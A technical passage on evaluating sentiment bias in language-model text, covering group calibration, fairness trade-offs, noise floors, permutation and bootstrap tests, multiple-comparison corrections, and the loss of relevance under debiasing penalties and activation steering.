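ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

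Here |Bₘ| is the number of texts in bin m and n is the total number of texts. If the scorer is 80% confident about each of 100 texts, it should be right on about 80 of them.

Calibration errors in opposite directions for different groups can cancel out in a pooled ECE. Suppose the scorer's confidence is always 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.9 on texts about group A and 0.7 on equally many texts about group B. Pooled accuracy is 0.8, so the pooled ECE is 0, but each group's ECE is 0.1.

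Calibration error can hide a difference in sentiment between groups. If the scorer labels all the texts about A and B positive with a sentiment score of 0.8, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups is 0, even though 90% of the texts about A are positive and only 70% of those about B. Comparing the two groups' ECEs would not reveal the problem either, because both are 0.10. The evaluator needs the signed difference between the share of positive texts and the score, which is +0.10 for A and −0.10 for B.

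Confidence can also be the wrong quantity to check. Suppose half the texts score 0.8 and 70% of them are positive, while the other half score 0.2 and 10% are positive. The scorer's confidence is 0.8 on every text and its accuracy is 0.8, so its ECE is 0. But the average sentiment score is 0.5, while only 40% of the texts are positive. For work on sentiment distributions, it is better to bin texts by sentiment score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of texts that are truly positive.

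### Bins and small groups

The number of bins affects the ECE. If 100 texts have a confidence of 0.6, another 100 have a confidence of 0.8, and accuracy is 0.7 for both sets, putting each set in its own bin gives an ECE of 0.10, while putting both in a single bin gives 0. Bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of texts. Bins of equal width are easier to compare between groups, but some may be almost empty.

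Using more bins also leaves fewer texts in each, which inflates the ECE through chance. A perfectly calibrated scorer with a confidence of 0.8 would show an average gap of about 0.07 in a bin of 20 texts and about 0.007 in a bin of 2,000. A scorer therefore tends to look worse calibrated on smaller groups even when it is not.

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured the effect by drawing 100 random subsets of each size from 771 sentences. One model's average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The inflation is modest here because the model was badly calibrated. Subsets of 500 overlap heavily, so 0.008 understates how much the result would vary with new sentences. An evaluator can make groups comparable by drawing equally large samples from each and using the same bins.

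### Why true labels are necessary

ECE requires a correct answer for every text. When a model continues "My friend is a baker, and we", there is no correct sentiment for the continuation, so the model's accuracy and ECE for sentiment are undefined. But people can label the tone of the finished text, and the evaluator can use those labels to measure the sentiment scorer's ECE. The evaluator can do the same for a language model that classifies other people's text.

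When the scorer is a language model, the evaluator must also decide how to obtain the model's confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) includes a test on emotional arousal, meaning how agitated or calm a text is. Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.194 using confidence from token probabilities and 0.475 using confidence expressed in words. An ECE for a language-model scorer therefore applies only to the method used to obtain the confidence.

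### Calibrated scores can still differ between groups

A scorer can be well calibrated within each group even when the groups' sentiment distributions differ. In this invented example, a scorer gives each of 100 texts per group a score of either 0.8 or 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts scored 0.8 | 50, of which 40 are positive | 70, of which 56 are positive |
| Texts scored 0.2 | 50, of which 10 are positive | 30, of which 6 are positive |
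| Average score | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Truly positive texts | 50 | 62 |

In both groups, 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are positive and 20% of those scored 0.2 are positive, so the scorer is perfectly calibrated. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' score distributions is still 0.12, because the model actually writes more positively about B.

A calibrated scorer can produce a distance between two groups whose texts don't differ in sentiment. Suppose half the texts about each group are positive. The scorer can't distinguish positive from negative texts about group A, so it gives them all 0.5. It does better on group B, where it gives half the texts 0.9 and half 0.1, and 90% of the first half and 10% of the second are positive. The scores are calibrated for both groups, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is 0.40. Both groups have the same average score, which is one reason to report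 the gap in averages alongside the distance. If the distance is large and the gap is small, human labels can show whether tone varies more in one group's texts or the scorer just gives them more confident scores.

### The conflict with equal error rates

We can also check whether a scorer treats groups alike by comparing its error rates across them. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, use versions of these rates that work with scores and equal 0 for a perfect scorer. For sentiment, the false-positive rate is the average score of truly negative texts, and the false-negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score for truly positive texts.

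In a calibrated group, the two rates are tied together. If n texts get a score of p, then np of them are positive, each with a shortfall of 1 − p, and n(1 − p) are negative, each with a score of p. Both totals are np(1 − p). Dividing by the number of negative and positive texts gives

false-negative rate = (1 − μ)/μ × false-positive rate

where μ is the *base rate*, the share of the group's texts that are truly positive.

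In the table above, both totals are 16 for each group. Group A has 50 negative and 50 positive texts, so its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 16/50 = 0.32. Group B has 38 negative and 62 positive texts, so its false-positive rate is 16/38 = 0.42 and its false-negative rate is 16/62 = 0.26. A better scorer would lower the totals, but the ratio of the false-negative rate to the false-positive rate would remain 1 for A and 0.61 for B, so the groups can share both rates only if the rates are 0.

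When two groups have different base rates, only a perfect classifier can be calibrated for both and have equal false positive and false negative rates across them. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved this impossibility theorem before Pleiss and colleagues, who gave a simpler proof and asked what happens if only one error rate has to match.

That is sometimes possible, but the method of Pleiss and colleagues does it by making the scorer worse for the group with the lower error. It replaces some of that group's scores, chosen at random, with the group's base rate. To raise B's false-negative rate to 0.32 in the example, about half the texts about B would have to get a score of 0.62, B's base rate. B's false-positive rate would then rise to 0.52, even further from A's. The expected Wasserstein-1 distance would grow from 0.12 to about 0.18, although the texts had not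 changed. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can meet both conditions with fewer errors without a better classifier.

### When both are nearly possible

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) limits how much the theorem matters in practice by requiring calibration of the scores but equal error rates only for the labels produced by applying a threshold to them. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns a single output that must satisfy both conditions.

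In the example, with a threshold of 0.5, the scorer mislabels 20% of A's negative texts and 20% of its positive ones, compared with 37% and 10% for B. Suppose a different scorer gives about 57 of B's texts a score of 0.87 and the other 43 a score of 0.29, and that 87% of the first group and 29% of the second are positive. This scorer is also calibrated, but it mislabels 20% of B's negative texts and 20% of its positive ones, the same rates as for A. Such a scorer may be hard to build, but it is mathematically possible.

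Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria if small departures from them are allowed. Pleiss and colleagues found that the conflict persists even for approximate versions, but how much it matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.52 and a false-positive rate of 0.32 in both groups, calibrated scores have false-negative rates of 0.32 and 0.295. An evaluator who tolerates a difference of 0.03 can therefore have both calibration and approximately equal error rates. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.62, the difference in false-negative rates is 0.12.

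In an audit of generated text, the conflict between calibration and equal error rates should fade if debiasing works, because the groups' shares of positive text move closer together. If the conflict remains, the choice depends on what the evaluator reports. Calibrated scores give the right average for each group. Equal error rates suit counts of labels because they can't create a gap between groups with the same base rate, but they do shrink real gaps. For example, if 50% of group A's texts and 62% of group B's are positive, a scorer with false positive and false negative rates of 20% would label 50% of A's texts and 57% of B's as positive.

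### Evidence on calibration by group

Sabir and colleagues tested six open models on sentences where the model has to choose a pronoun, such as "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him". People had labelled each sentence by the gender it stereotypically suggests, and "accuracy" means agreement with those labels. A perfectly calibrated model's confidence would therefore match how often its choices agree with human stereotypes, which doesn't make the model fair.

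On sentences that end with the pronoun, ECE ranged from 0.076 for GPT-J-6B to 0.327 for Gemma-2-9B. Sabir and colleagues also computed ECE separately for sentences where the model preferred the male pronoun and those where it preferred the female pronoun, then averaged the two results to get a score they call Gender-ECE. Llama-3.1-8B had almost equal errors, 0.112 for male and 0.109 for female, while Falcon-3-7B had 0.081 and 0.217.

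The result can reverse when the sentences are grouped differently. On WinoBias, a standard set of sentences about occupations, Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.438 for male pronouns and 0.156 for female ones when the sentences were grouped by the pronoun the model chose. When they were grouped by the human label, the errors were 0.067 for male and 0.895 for female. Sabir and colleagues conclude from the second grouping that most of the models are less reliable for female pronouns.

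However, that grouping is not a sound test of calibration. Suppose a model chooses "he" with a confidence of 0.7 in 100 sentences and is right in 70, which is perfect calibration. Its accuracy is 1 on the 70 sentences labelled male, giving an error of 0.3, and 0 on the 30 labelled female, giving an error of 0.7. The large female error for Gemma shows that it confidently chose "he" too often, but part of any such gap comes from sorting by the correct answer. Sentiment evaluators should group texts by whom they are about, never by their true or predicted sentiment.

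Sabir and colleagues then adjusted the models' probabilities using half of the WinoBias sentences and tested the adjusted models on the rest. Gemma's ECE fell from 0.429 to 0.025, while its accuracy rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%. The adjusted model was well calibrated mainly because its confidence was close to 50%. The researchers state that adjusting confidence does not remove bias.

Evidence on sentiment itself comes mostly from studies of dialect, and most of it concerns labels. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six language models classified the sentiment of posts in African American English and in Standard American English. To exclude errors caused by translation, the researchers kept only posts that got the same label after translation into the standard dialect and back. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts got different labels in the two dialects.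 If both versions express the same sentiment, at least one label is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared the predictions of emotion classifiers with the labels on tweets. One of the classifiers, SpanEmo, had a false-positive rate of 25% on tweets with few features of African American English and 60% on tweets with many.

Calibration isn't always worse on less common dialects. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports results for a classifier called Jev, which was expected to be poorly calibrated on Indian English. Its calibration error there was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. The test had only 266 texts, and chance tends to raise the measured error in a small sample, so the low figure is more credible. The next lowest error on that task among the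 22 models tested was 0.181. A scorer's calibration for one group can't be inferred from its results for another group or from another scorer's calibration.

### What debiasing does to calibration

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, provides the most direct recent test, though it concerns toxicity, not sentiment. Surana used three methods to train DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments. Ordinary training gave all comments equal weight. Reweighting gave more weight to comments from rare groups. Group DRO focused on whichever group the model performed worst on.

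With ordinary training, the overall ECE was 0.013, but for comments that mentioned one of eight identities, such as "Muslim" or "female", it was 0.029 to 0.134 higher than for comments that mentioned none. Reweighting made the model better at separating harmless comments about these groups from toxic ones, but widened the calibration gaps to as much as 0.232. Group DRO left no gap distinguishable from zero, because calibration became poor for all comments. The ECE for comments that mentioned no identity rose from 0.010 to 0.118, so reporting only the gaps would make Group DRO look successful.

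The gaps under ordinary training are probably inflated partly by small group sizes. The largest gap, 0.134, belongs to the smallest group, 83 comments that mention Jewish people. The three smallest gaps belong to the three largest groups, which have 474 to 566 comments each, while the comparison group has 18,217. Surana computes confidence intervals by resampling the same comments, which doesn't remove this inflation. The evidence that reweighting does harm is stronger for comments about White people. The gap for this group rose from 0.077 to 0.232 on the same 276 comments, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

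Surana also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one number to make all its predictions more or less confident. It changed nothing in any of the three models, because a single number can't correct errors that differ between groups.

The closest test for sentiment is in an older paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, in which Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) applied seven debiasing methods to classifiers of happy and sad tweets in Standard American and African American English. They tested whether a classifier's uncertainty helps to find its mistakes, by setting aside the least certain predictions and counting the errors among the rest. They did not measure ECE, and a classifier can do well on their test and still be miscalibrated. If its confidence were 0.99 whenever it was right and 0.98 whenever it was wrong, every mistake would have lower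 confidence than every correct prediction, but the classifier would still be far too confident about its mistakes.

When dialect and sentiment were correlated in the test tweets, as they had been in training, debiasing made the uncertainty estimates less useful. But when each sentiment had equal numbers of tweets in both dialects, five of the seven methods improved fairness, accuracy and the usefulness of the uncertainty estimates. The other two identified mistakes so badly that Kuzmin and colleagues left them off the chart. In a separate test on biographies that kept the training correlation, one method lowered accuracy by only 1.5% in relative terms but made the measure of undetected errors 34% worse.

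In both studies the debiased model was the classifier. When the debiased model is a generator, the same scorer rates different texts, so its calibration can change. A scorer that is accurate on openly hostile text may be inaccurate on the bland or mildly cold text that replaces it. People should therefore label a sample of texts for each group before and after debiasing. If the scorer's signed error shifts by about as much as the gap between the groups, the apparent improvement may have come from the scorer.

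## Separating a real gap from sampling noise

Even with a perfect scorer, two sets of texts from the same model and prompt will almost never have identical sentiment distributions. For example, if an evaluator samples two sets of 50 texts about bakers and the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the sets will average about 0.06 by chance alone.

When there is no real gap between two groups, the difference between their average scores is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages out to zero over many repetitions. Distances don't cancel this way because they can't be negative, and the average distance produced by chance alone is called the noise floor.

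### How high the floor is

The floor is easiest to derive for the KL divergence from a fixed reference. Suppose a model's true shares of K sentiment classes equal the reference shares qₖ, and an evaluator samples n texts from the model.

1. Let dₖ be the observed share of class k minus qₖ. When these differences are small, the KL divergence is close to ½ × Σₖ dₖ²/qₖ.
2. The number of texts in a class varies like the number of heads from a biased coin, so dₖ² averages qₖ(1 − qₖ)/n.
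3. Substituting this gives Σₖ (1 − qₖ)/(2n). The K shares add up to 1, so the result is (K − 1)/(2n).

With three classes and 100 texts, the floor is 0.01 nats. Similar approximations give the other rows below.

| Measure | Floor | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, three classes, sample against a fixed reference | (K − 1)/(2n) | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Jensen–Shannon in nats, three classes, two samples of n | (K − 1)/(4n) | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
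| Proportion error, sample against equal thirds | 0.376/√n | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Wasserstein-1, evenly spread scores, two samples of n | 0.443/√n | 0.063 | 0.044 | 0.014 |

The floor is an average, so a single result can easily exceed it. In the earlier worked example, group A's KL divergence from the reference was 0.025. A model that matched the reference exactly would score at least that much in about 8% of samples of 100 texts.

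Because of sampling noise, even a perfectly fair model has a nonzero expected distance between groups. Averaging over more pairs of groups doesn't lower this floor, because every distance in the individual fairness score has it. With 1,000 evenly spread scores per prompt, such a model would still score about 0.014. Generating four times as many texts per prompt halves the Wasserstein-1 floor and quarters the KL floor.

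The Wasserstein-1 floor also depends on how widely the scores spread. It is highest, at about 0.56/√n, when half the texts score 0 and half score 1. Evaluators can measure the floor on their own data by sampling the same model twice with the same prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this check a null test. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar finite-sample check for AP-Bench.

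Subtracting the floor from the result works reasonably well for KL from a fixed reference. The upward bias there stays near (K − 1)/(2n) even if there is a real difference, provided no class is very rare. For Wasserstein-1, subtracting the floor can overcorrect when one group's positive rate is well above the other's at nearly every threshold. Chance then lowers the measured distance about as often as it raises it, so there is little bias to subtract.

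### A permutation test for two groups

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the observed one. If the group word has no effect, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, so the evaluator can shuffle them. For texts from one template:

1. Compute the distance between the scores for A and the scores for B.
2. Pool the scores and deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
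3. Compute the distance between the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and count the shuffles, c, whose distance is at least as large as the observed one.
5. Calculate the p-value, (c + 1)/(10,000 + 1). Adding 1 to both numbers counts the observed arrangement itself.

Suppose three texts about A score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three about B score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The distance is 0.30. There are 20 ways to split the six scores into two labelled groups of three, and only two of them give a distance that large: the observed split and the same split with the labels swapped. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With only three texts per group, the p-value can never fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

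*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses this test to compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the prompt. The test assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that if there is no true difference, every ordering of the pooled outputs is equally likely. With several templates, the evaluator should shuffle only within each template. Otherwise, a shuffle could assign most of the texts from a template with a gloomy opening to one group.

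### Why prompts are the unit

Shuffling texts within each of ten templates tests whether the group word changes the tone after those ten openings. Most evaluators want to know whether it also changes the tone after other openings, and 1,000 texts from one template are evidence about only that template.

Suppose the true gap in average sentiment varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.05. With ten templates and 1,000 texts per group for each template, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.016, and sampling more texts from the same templates would hardly reduce it. An evaluator who treated all 10,000 texts per group as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3, would calculate a standard error of only 0.004.

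This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A large number of prompts can also hide how few templates they come from. *SocialStigmaQA* (2023), which tests for bias about 93 stigmas, has 10,360 prompts but only 37 templates.

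To test for a consistent gap across templates, the evaluator can swap all the texts about A with all those about B in a random selection of templates, recompute the pooled distance, and repeat this many times. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses a similar test on two versions of each test question, swapping them with a probability of one half in each of 10,000 rounds. Five templates are too few to show significance at the 0.05 level, because the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

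The individual fairness score can't serve as the statistic in this test. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so swapping whole sets never changes the score. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a measure of the spread of scores within matched sets of prompts, for which the test always returns a p-value of 1. The paper uses the range of the groups' averages across sets instead.

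### A bootstrap interval for a distance

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To get an interval for the distance between two groups over 40 templates:

1. Draw 40 templates at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every text about both groups that belongs to each template drawn.
3. Compute the distance.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the distances.

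*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, resamples whole clusters in this way when several outputs come from the same question.

Resampling the texts tends to inflate the distance between two sets, because each resample adds new noise to the noise already in the data. In the example of two sets of 50 texts about bakers, the true distance is 0 and the measured distance averages 0.06, but the resampled distances would average about 0.09. An interval built from resampled distances will almost always exclude 0, because a resampled distance is hardly ever exactly 0. An interval above 0 is therefore not evidence of a gap, and the evaluator still needs the permutation test.

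Morla and colleagues use a version of the bootstrap called BCa, which adjusts the interval for bias and skew. Reporting an interval for the signed difference in averages also helps, because that interval can include 0. With only ten templates, any bootstrap interval is rough.

### Testing many groups at once

At a threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 gives a false alarm when there are no gaps. Comparing every pair of ten countries on ten templates takes 450 tests, so a perfectly fair model would produce about 22 significant results.

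The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Holm's* method applies that strict threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one to each that follows. Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It ranks m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05/m, and counts all results up to that point as significant. *evalci* applies either Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg to all the comparisons, including any that a user might leave out of the report.

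*Detecting Subtle Biases* (Bali, Farsi and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly tests accumulate. The researchers gave 12 models 1,016 short scenarios about a person who did something ethical, unethical or neutral (such as closing a door). The models rated how likely the person was to belong to each of several groups, for instance citizens and immigrants, and the researchers converted the ratings into shares. For each of 16 groups, they ran two permutation tests, one comparing the shares in ethical and neutral scenarios and the other comparing those in unethical and neutral scenarios.

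Neutral scenarios served as the reference because the models didn't divide even those equally. Llama-3.1-8B gave citizens a share of 0.75 for neutral acts. All 12 models associated capitalists, AI sceptics, people with at most a diploma and overweight people more with unethical acts than with ethical ones.

Bali and colleagues' design involves 384 tests, and they mention no correction for multiple comparisons. Of the p-values they list, 326 are below 0.05, whereas chance would produce about 19 if there were no real shifts. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 324 would still be significant. None would survive a Bonferroni correction, because its threshold is 0.00013 and the smallest p-value listed is 0.0002. That is about the lowest value that 10,000 shuffles can give in a two-sided test, so a correction this strict would need more shuffles.

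Multiple comparisons therefore don't explain the overall finding, but subject matter could explain part of a shift because the neutral scenarios don't match the others in context. Individual results also need checking. For Llama-3.1-8B, the summary table marks the shifts for all three political ideologies in unethical scenarios as significant, but the listed p-values are 0.051, 0.52 and 0.56.

Evaluators should decide which tests to group before seeing the results. Morla and colleagues changed their grouping after noticing that two rows used overlapping data. They report that four results remained significant under the new grouping and that six would have under the original one.

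### Why the largest gap is inflated

Reporting only the most extreme groups also exaggerates the gap. Suppose ten groups have identical sentiment distributions with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the evaluator samples 100 texts about each. Two groups chosen in advance will differ in average sentiment by about 0.03. The warmest and coldest of the ten will differ by about 0.09, because the evaluator has selected the groups with the largest sampling errors in each direction.

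Morla and colleagues had models judge job applicants, borrowers and patients whose profiles differed only in names that signalled race and gender. The spread across six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and in an early draft they mistakenly took this ratio as evidence of substantial disparity. They then proved that normally distributed noise with no disparity gives an expected ratio of 2.25 for six groups and 2.73 for ten. The spread should therefore be compared with the spread expected from noise alone across the same number of groups.

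Summaries that use every group have a similar bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that the variance between groups' measured results overstates the true variance, because it includes each group's sampling noise.

A permutation test can correct for searching many pairs for the largest gap. The evaluator records the largest distance among all pairs in each shuffle, and after all the shuffles compares the largest observed distance with those records. The evaluator can also check the pair with the largest gap on newly sampled texts.

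### Analysing several factors together

Separate tests for each pair of groups also miss how the group word interacts with other features of a prompt. Powers, Baldini and colleagues (2025), in *Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis*, note that earlier analyses compared only one to three factors at a time, usually in tables and heatmaps without principled tests. They sort factors by whether they describe the subject, the form of the prompt, or the model and its settings. After checking which combinations of factors a benchmark covers, they analyse the factors and their interactions together, using methods from clinical trials. They applied this approach to *SocialStigmaQA* and gained insights that the original analysis had not provided.

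An earlier paper by Powers, Baldini and colleagues, *Statistical Bias in Bias Benchmark Design* (2024), shows why coverage matters. It examined the race questions in BBQ, a widely used question-answering benchmark. Over half of the nearly 2,000 prompts about African-American people had male subjects, but the original analysis left gender out. Some of the bias that analysis attributed to race may therefore come from gender, although the imbalance alone doesn't prove that.

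In a sentiment test, one analysis could include group, template, temperature and model as factors. An interaction between group and template would mean that the gap between groups varies by template.

### When a significant gap is too small to matter

With enough texts, a test will detect any gap, however small. In the study by Bali and colleagues, GPT-4o gave citizens a share of 0.51 in ethical scenarios and 0.50 in neutral ones, with a p-value of 0.0004. Llama-3.1-8B gave citizens 0.79 in ethical scenarios and 0.28 in unethical ones. Both models' results for citizens are statistically significant, but only Llama's differences are large.

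A non-significant result may only mean the sample was small. To show that a gap is negligible, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, such as 0.03, and check that the gap's whole confidence interval lies below it.

A gap can also exceed sampling noise even when group membership contributes little to it. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, edited descriptions of patients, for example by swapping the gender or adding expressive language, and had two Llama models answer triage questions about them. The effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, it was not distinguishable from the effect of a harmless paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text.

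For sentiment, the equivalent check is to reword each template slightly, keep the group the same and compute the distance. This check is strict because paraphrases can change the meaning a little. The direction of the shift also matters, because rewording may raise or lower the sentiment at random, while a group word always lowers it.

### Reporting a change after debiasing

Comparing p-values is a poor way to judge a debiasing method. A gap with a p-value of 0.04 before and 0.06 after has stopped being significant, but may hardly have changed. The evaluator should estimate the change itself:

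1. Use the same prompts, scorer and number of texts for both models.
2. Draw the prompts with replacement and use the same draw for both models, as Yang and colleagues do for their two conditions. This keeps the pairing, so differences between prompts partly cancel.
3. Compute the distance before minus the distance after, and repeat to get an interval for the change.
4. Report both distances, the change with its interval, and the noise floor for each model.

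A hypothetical report might read: "Across 40 templates, with 200 texts per group for each template, the average distance fell from 0.09 to 0.05, a reduction of 0.04 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06). The noise floor was 0.03 for both models." The remaining distance of 0.05 is only 0.02 above the noise floor.

Debiasing can lower the noise floor itself. If it makes all the texts more neutral, their scores vary less, and the measured distance falls even if the groups were already alike. Selection can also exaggerate the improvement. If a developer picks the pairs with the largest gaps before debiasing and remeasures only those, the gaps will tend to shrink even if the method does nothing. New samples from the original model for those pairs give a fair baseline.

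Resampling prompts doesn't account for the randomness of training. If the method retrains the model, the developer should repeat the training with several random seeds and report how much the change varies between them.

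## Testing methods that make the model treat groups alike

A debiasing method can reduce the distance between two groups' sentiment distributions to the noise floor by teaching the model to ignore whom the text is about. Texts about bakers and accountants then match in tone because they contain little about either job. A test of such a method has to measure both the drop in distance and any loss of relevance to the subject.

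Huang and colleagues introduced this kind of test for sentiment in 2020. They trained one model with 708 million weights on news articles and another with 257 million on Wikipedia. Both models could only continue a text and are now of historical interest, but the problems the researchers met recur in methods from 2025 and 2026.

### Two penalties from 2020

The direct way to train for equal sentiment would be to sample many texts after each prompt, score them, and penalise the Wasserstein-1 distance. Doing this at every step of training would cost far too much. Huang and colleagues instead penalised differences in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token and uses to predict what follows. They trained in three steps:

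1. Train the language model in the ordinary way, to predict the next token.
2. Train a small sentiment classifier that reads the model's hidden states instead of the text. Google's sentiment service supplied the labels, and only sentences with strongly positive or negative scores went into the training set.
3. Continue training the language model on passages that contain a group word. For each passage, cut the text off at that word, make a second version with another group's word in its place, and compute the hidden states for both.

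In the third step, training minimises

loss = prediction error + λ × difference between the two versions

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two methods differ in how they define the difference. The *hidden-state penalty* averages the hidden states of the last two layers and takes 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 0 when they point in the same direction. The *sentiment penalty* first passes both averages through the classifier from step 2, then compares only what comes out.

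The hidden states for "accountant" and "designer" should differ, because "accountant" makes tax a likely topic and "designer" makes fashion likely. The hidden-state penalty discourages all such differences. The sentiment penalty should remove only differences in sentiment, but it depends on the classifier. That classifier was 98.7% accurate on news sentences with strong sentiment, which is little evidence that it can detect the mild differences that make up much of a sentiment gap.

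### The loss of relevance

Both penalties lowered the individual and group scores for occupations, countries and names, and a larger λ usually lowered them further. The evaluation used the ten templates per attribute and 1,000 samples per prompt described earlier.

To measure relevance, Huang and colleagues used a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. They counted a continuation as relevant if its vector and the prompt's had a cosine similarity above 0.4. They also counted how many continuations named the group. These are the results for occupations with the news model:

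| Model | λ | Relevant | Names the occupation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | – | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| Hidden-state penalty | 1 | 12.8% | 5.6% | 17.6 |
| Hidden-state penalty | 10 | 7.3% | 2.2% | 17.8 |
| Hidden-state penalty | 100 | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.5 |
| Sentiment penalty | 10 | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 |
| Sentiment penalty | 100 | 10.8% | 4.5% | 17.7 |
| Sentiment penalty | 1,000 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 |

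With the hidden-state penalty at 100, the model produced two-thirds fewer relevant continuations and over four-fifths fewer that named the occupation. The starting share of relevant continuations, 17.9%, looks low partly because the threshold is strict. For example, a continuation of the baker prompt about "getting together to bake cookies" counted as irrelevant with a similarity of 0.301. The drop is therefore more informative than the starting share. The similarity measure agreed fairly well with people's ratings of relevance (correlation 0.72).

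With the hidden-state penalty at an extreme value of 1,000 and the same random seed, the model continued both a sentence about a new job as a sheriff and one about a new job as a designer with "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart". A model like this would score very well on both fairness measures.

The measured distance can also fall because the model mentions the group less often. If the word "accountant" itself changes the scorer's output, it creates a false gap between groups, which shrinks when the model stops writing the word, even if the tone hasn't changed.

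The same λ doesn't make both penalties equally strong, so it is fairer to compare models with similar individual fairness scores. On the news data, the sentiment penalty preserved more relevance than the other penalty did at a similar score, but it still reduced relevance. On the Wikipedia model, a sentiment penalty of 100 cut the share of relevant continuations about occupations from 40.3% to 22.6%.

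### Why perplexity misses it

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. A model with a perplexity of 18 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 18 equally likely tokens. In the table, perplexity rises by at most 3%, while relevance falls sharply.

One reason is that perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens depend on the group word. If one token in a hundred became half as probable, perplexity would rise only from 17.9 to 18.0. Huang and colleagues also computed perplexity on only the articles that contain a group word, where it rose from 18.0 to 18.5, but most tokens in those articles have little to do with the group either.

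The other reason is that the test has the model predict each word from the human-written text before it. In an article about an accountant, the earlier sentences mention audits and tax, so a model that ignores the word "accountant" can still predict what comes next. When the model generates its own text, it can get the subject only from the prompt.

### The human check

People also rated 50 continuations per prompt from the news model before and after training with a sentiment penalty of 100. Huang and colleagues computed the individual score from those ratings. The score fell from 0.333 to 0.056 for "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you", and from 0.291 to 0.155 for "Libya is" and "Iceland is".

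With 50 texts per prompt, two identical distributions would typically score roughly 0.06 to 0.08, unless nearly all the texts are neutral. A score of 0.056 is therefore no higher than expected from noise, although a small real gap could also produce it. The score of 0.155 is about twice the level expected from noise, so Libya and Iceland probably still differ.

The fall for the two occupations is too large to be due to chance. The fall of 0.136 for the two countries is less certain, because its standard error is around 0.1 if the ratings are widely spread. The check also covers only one template and one pair for each attribute, while there are 406 possible pairs of occupations. Its main value is that it doesn't use an automatic scorer.

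### When one scorer both trains and judges

An evaluation is *circular* when the scorer that guided the training is also used to evaluate the result. If the scorer can't detect sarcasm, training with it could turn open hostility towards one group into sarcastic praise, which the scorer would count as positive. The measured distance would fall to 0, but readers would still notice the hostility.

The sentiment penalty carried this risk because it used labels from Google's service, but the two other scorers that Huang and colleagues used showed the same trend. The hidden-state penalty provides a further check because it uses no sentiment labels, and it also reduced bias as measured by Google's service. These checks are good but incomplete because scorers with different origins can still make the same errors, which the human ratings help to catch.

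Circularity can also enter through the test questions, as a more recent method shows.

### Steering activations

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It first trains a simple classifier to detect, from the activations at the last token of the prompt, whether the model is about to give a biased answer. When the classifier detects one, *FairSteer* adds a *steering vector* to the activations in a middle layer.

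The vector is the average difference in activations between two versions of 110 questions from BBQ, the question-answering benchmark. One version of each question ends with a stereotyped answer and the other with an answer such as "not enough information". The method therefore pushes the model from stereotyped answers towards cautious ones, and doesn't directly equalise anything between groups.

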